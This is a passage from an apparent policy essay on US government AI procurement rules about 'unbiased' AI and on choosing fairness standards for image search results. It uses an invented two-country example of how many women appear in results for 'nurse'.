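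Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. That summer the General Services Administration, which writes purchasing rules used across the government, consulted on a draft contract clause. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the draft.

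The final clause took effect on 19 October. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on building in ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards factual answers, but the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". By contrast, a Pentagon memo of 20 October states that compliance with the White House's directives is mandatory and supplies standard contract language for enforcing the principles, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*.

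A government that demands neutrality from an image generator is still choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose an agency's image generator shows women in 60% of its pictures of nurses, in a country where women hold 90% of nursing jobs. Truthfulness seems to favour showing more women, but a developer who raised the figure would be changing the representation of the sexes. An official could sensibly say that changes towards the facts don't count as manipulation, which would make the workforce the standard. If the official forbids all changes, the standard becomes whatever mix the training happened to produce.

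The exception for judgements that users can see is easier to defend. Read generously, it lets a developer have a target as long as the target isn't hidden. It would also cover a target that the user declares, as in Nizam and Davis's tool, because the user would have prompted it. A law that only required targets to be visible could survive a change of government better than a law about who should appear. It would also interfere less with a search company's editorial choices, which an American court has held are protected by the First Amendment.

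### Leaving it to competition

If search engines adopted different standards of fairness and disclosed them, nobody would need to settle which standard is right. One engine could match the demographics of the workforce, another could show each group equally, and people could use whichever they preferred. Pinterest has in effect taken this approach for beauty searches by making a range of skin tones part of its product.

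Google dominates general image search. Of the people who installed Gleason and colleagues' browser extension in 2020, 66% used Google Images, 14% used Bing's and 10% used both. Google handled 87% of the image searches. People who use only one engine don't see what the other would have shown them. In this case, many would have noticed little difference in skin tone, because the second-lightest of ten tones was the most common on both.

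Competition may also reward qualities other than fairness. People choose a search engine for its speed or maps, or because it came with their phone, and the demographic mix in its image results for "nurse" is unlikely to change their minds. People demeaned by a results page can't escape it by switching engines, because everyone else still sees it. Rival engines are more useful as a check on a company that has set a bad default than as a way of choosing the default, and they can be a check only if companies disclose what they do.

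### "Nurse" in two countries

An invented case shows how these arrangements differ. Country A has 200,000 nurses, 90% of them women, and Country B has 100,000, 60% of them women. Across both countries, 80% of nurses are women. People in each country type "nurse" in the same language and get a page of 20 pictures.

| Default | Women on the page in A | Women on the page in B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares everywhere | 10 | 10 |
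| The two workforces combined | 16 | 16 |
| Each country's own workforce | 18 | 12 |

A company that wants one rule for the whole world can choose either of the first two rows. Equal shares are simple, but in A they show men at five times their share of the workforce. The combined figure matches neither country and makes nursing in B look more female than it is. Matching each country's workforce gives people an accurate picture of nursing where they live, but a boy in A who might like the job would see only two men.

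Suppose the company uses the national figures as its default and adds a menu. The boy's teacher can switch to equal shares, and a nurse in A who is thinking of moving can ask for B's figures. Both need to know the menu exists, and a notice on the page would help. A panel of nurses could review the photographs, without changing the number of men, so that the two men in A don't both appear as comic figures.

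Letting each government set the number of men shown would work less well. Country A's health minister might require ten men in the results to help with recruitment, and a later minister who thought nursing was for women could require none. A law that made the company publish its source and offer the menu would give neither minister that power.

If each country's clicks set the gender balance of its image results, two countries with identical workforces could see different results if their users' attitudes toward gender differ. In Otterbacher and colleagues' study, Indian participants scored higher on both kinds of sexism than Americans, who scored higher than British participants, but the samples were small.

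Race is harder to correct for than gender because countries don't count it in the same way. If country A publishes the race of its nurses and country B doesn't, the company can match its image results to the workforce in A but not in B. A tool like Nizam and Davis's would then fall back on equal shares of skin types in B. Users in the two countries would see results built to different standards of fairness because of what their statistics offices collect, unless the company left the racial mix in B alone and told people that it had.
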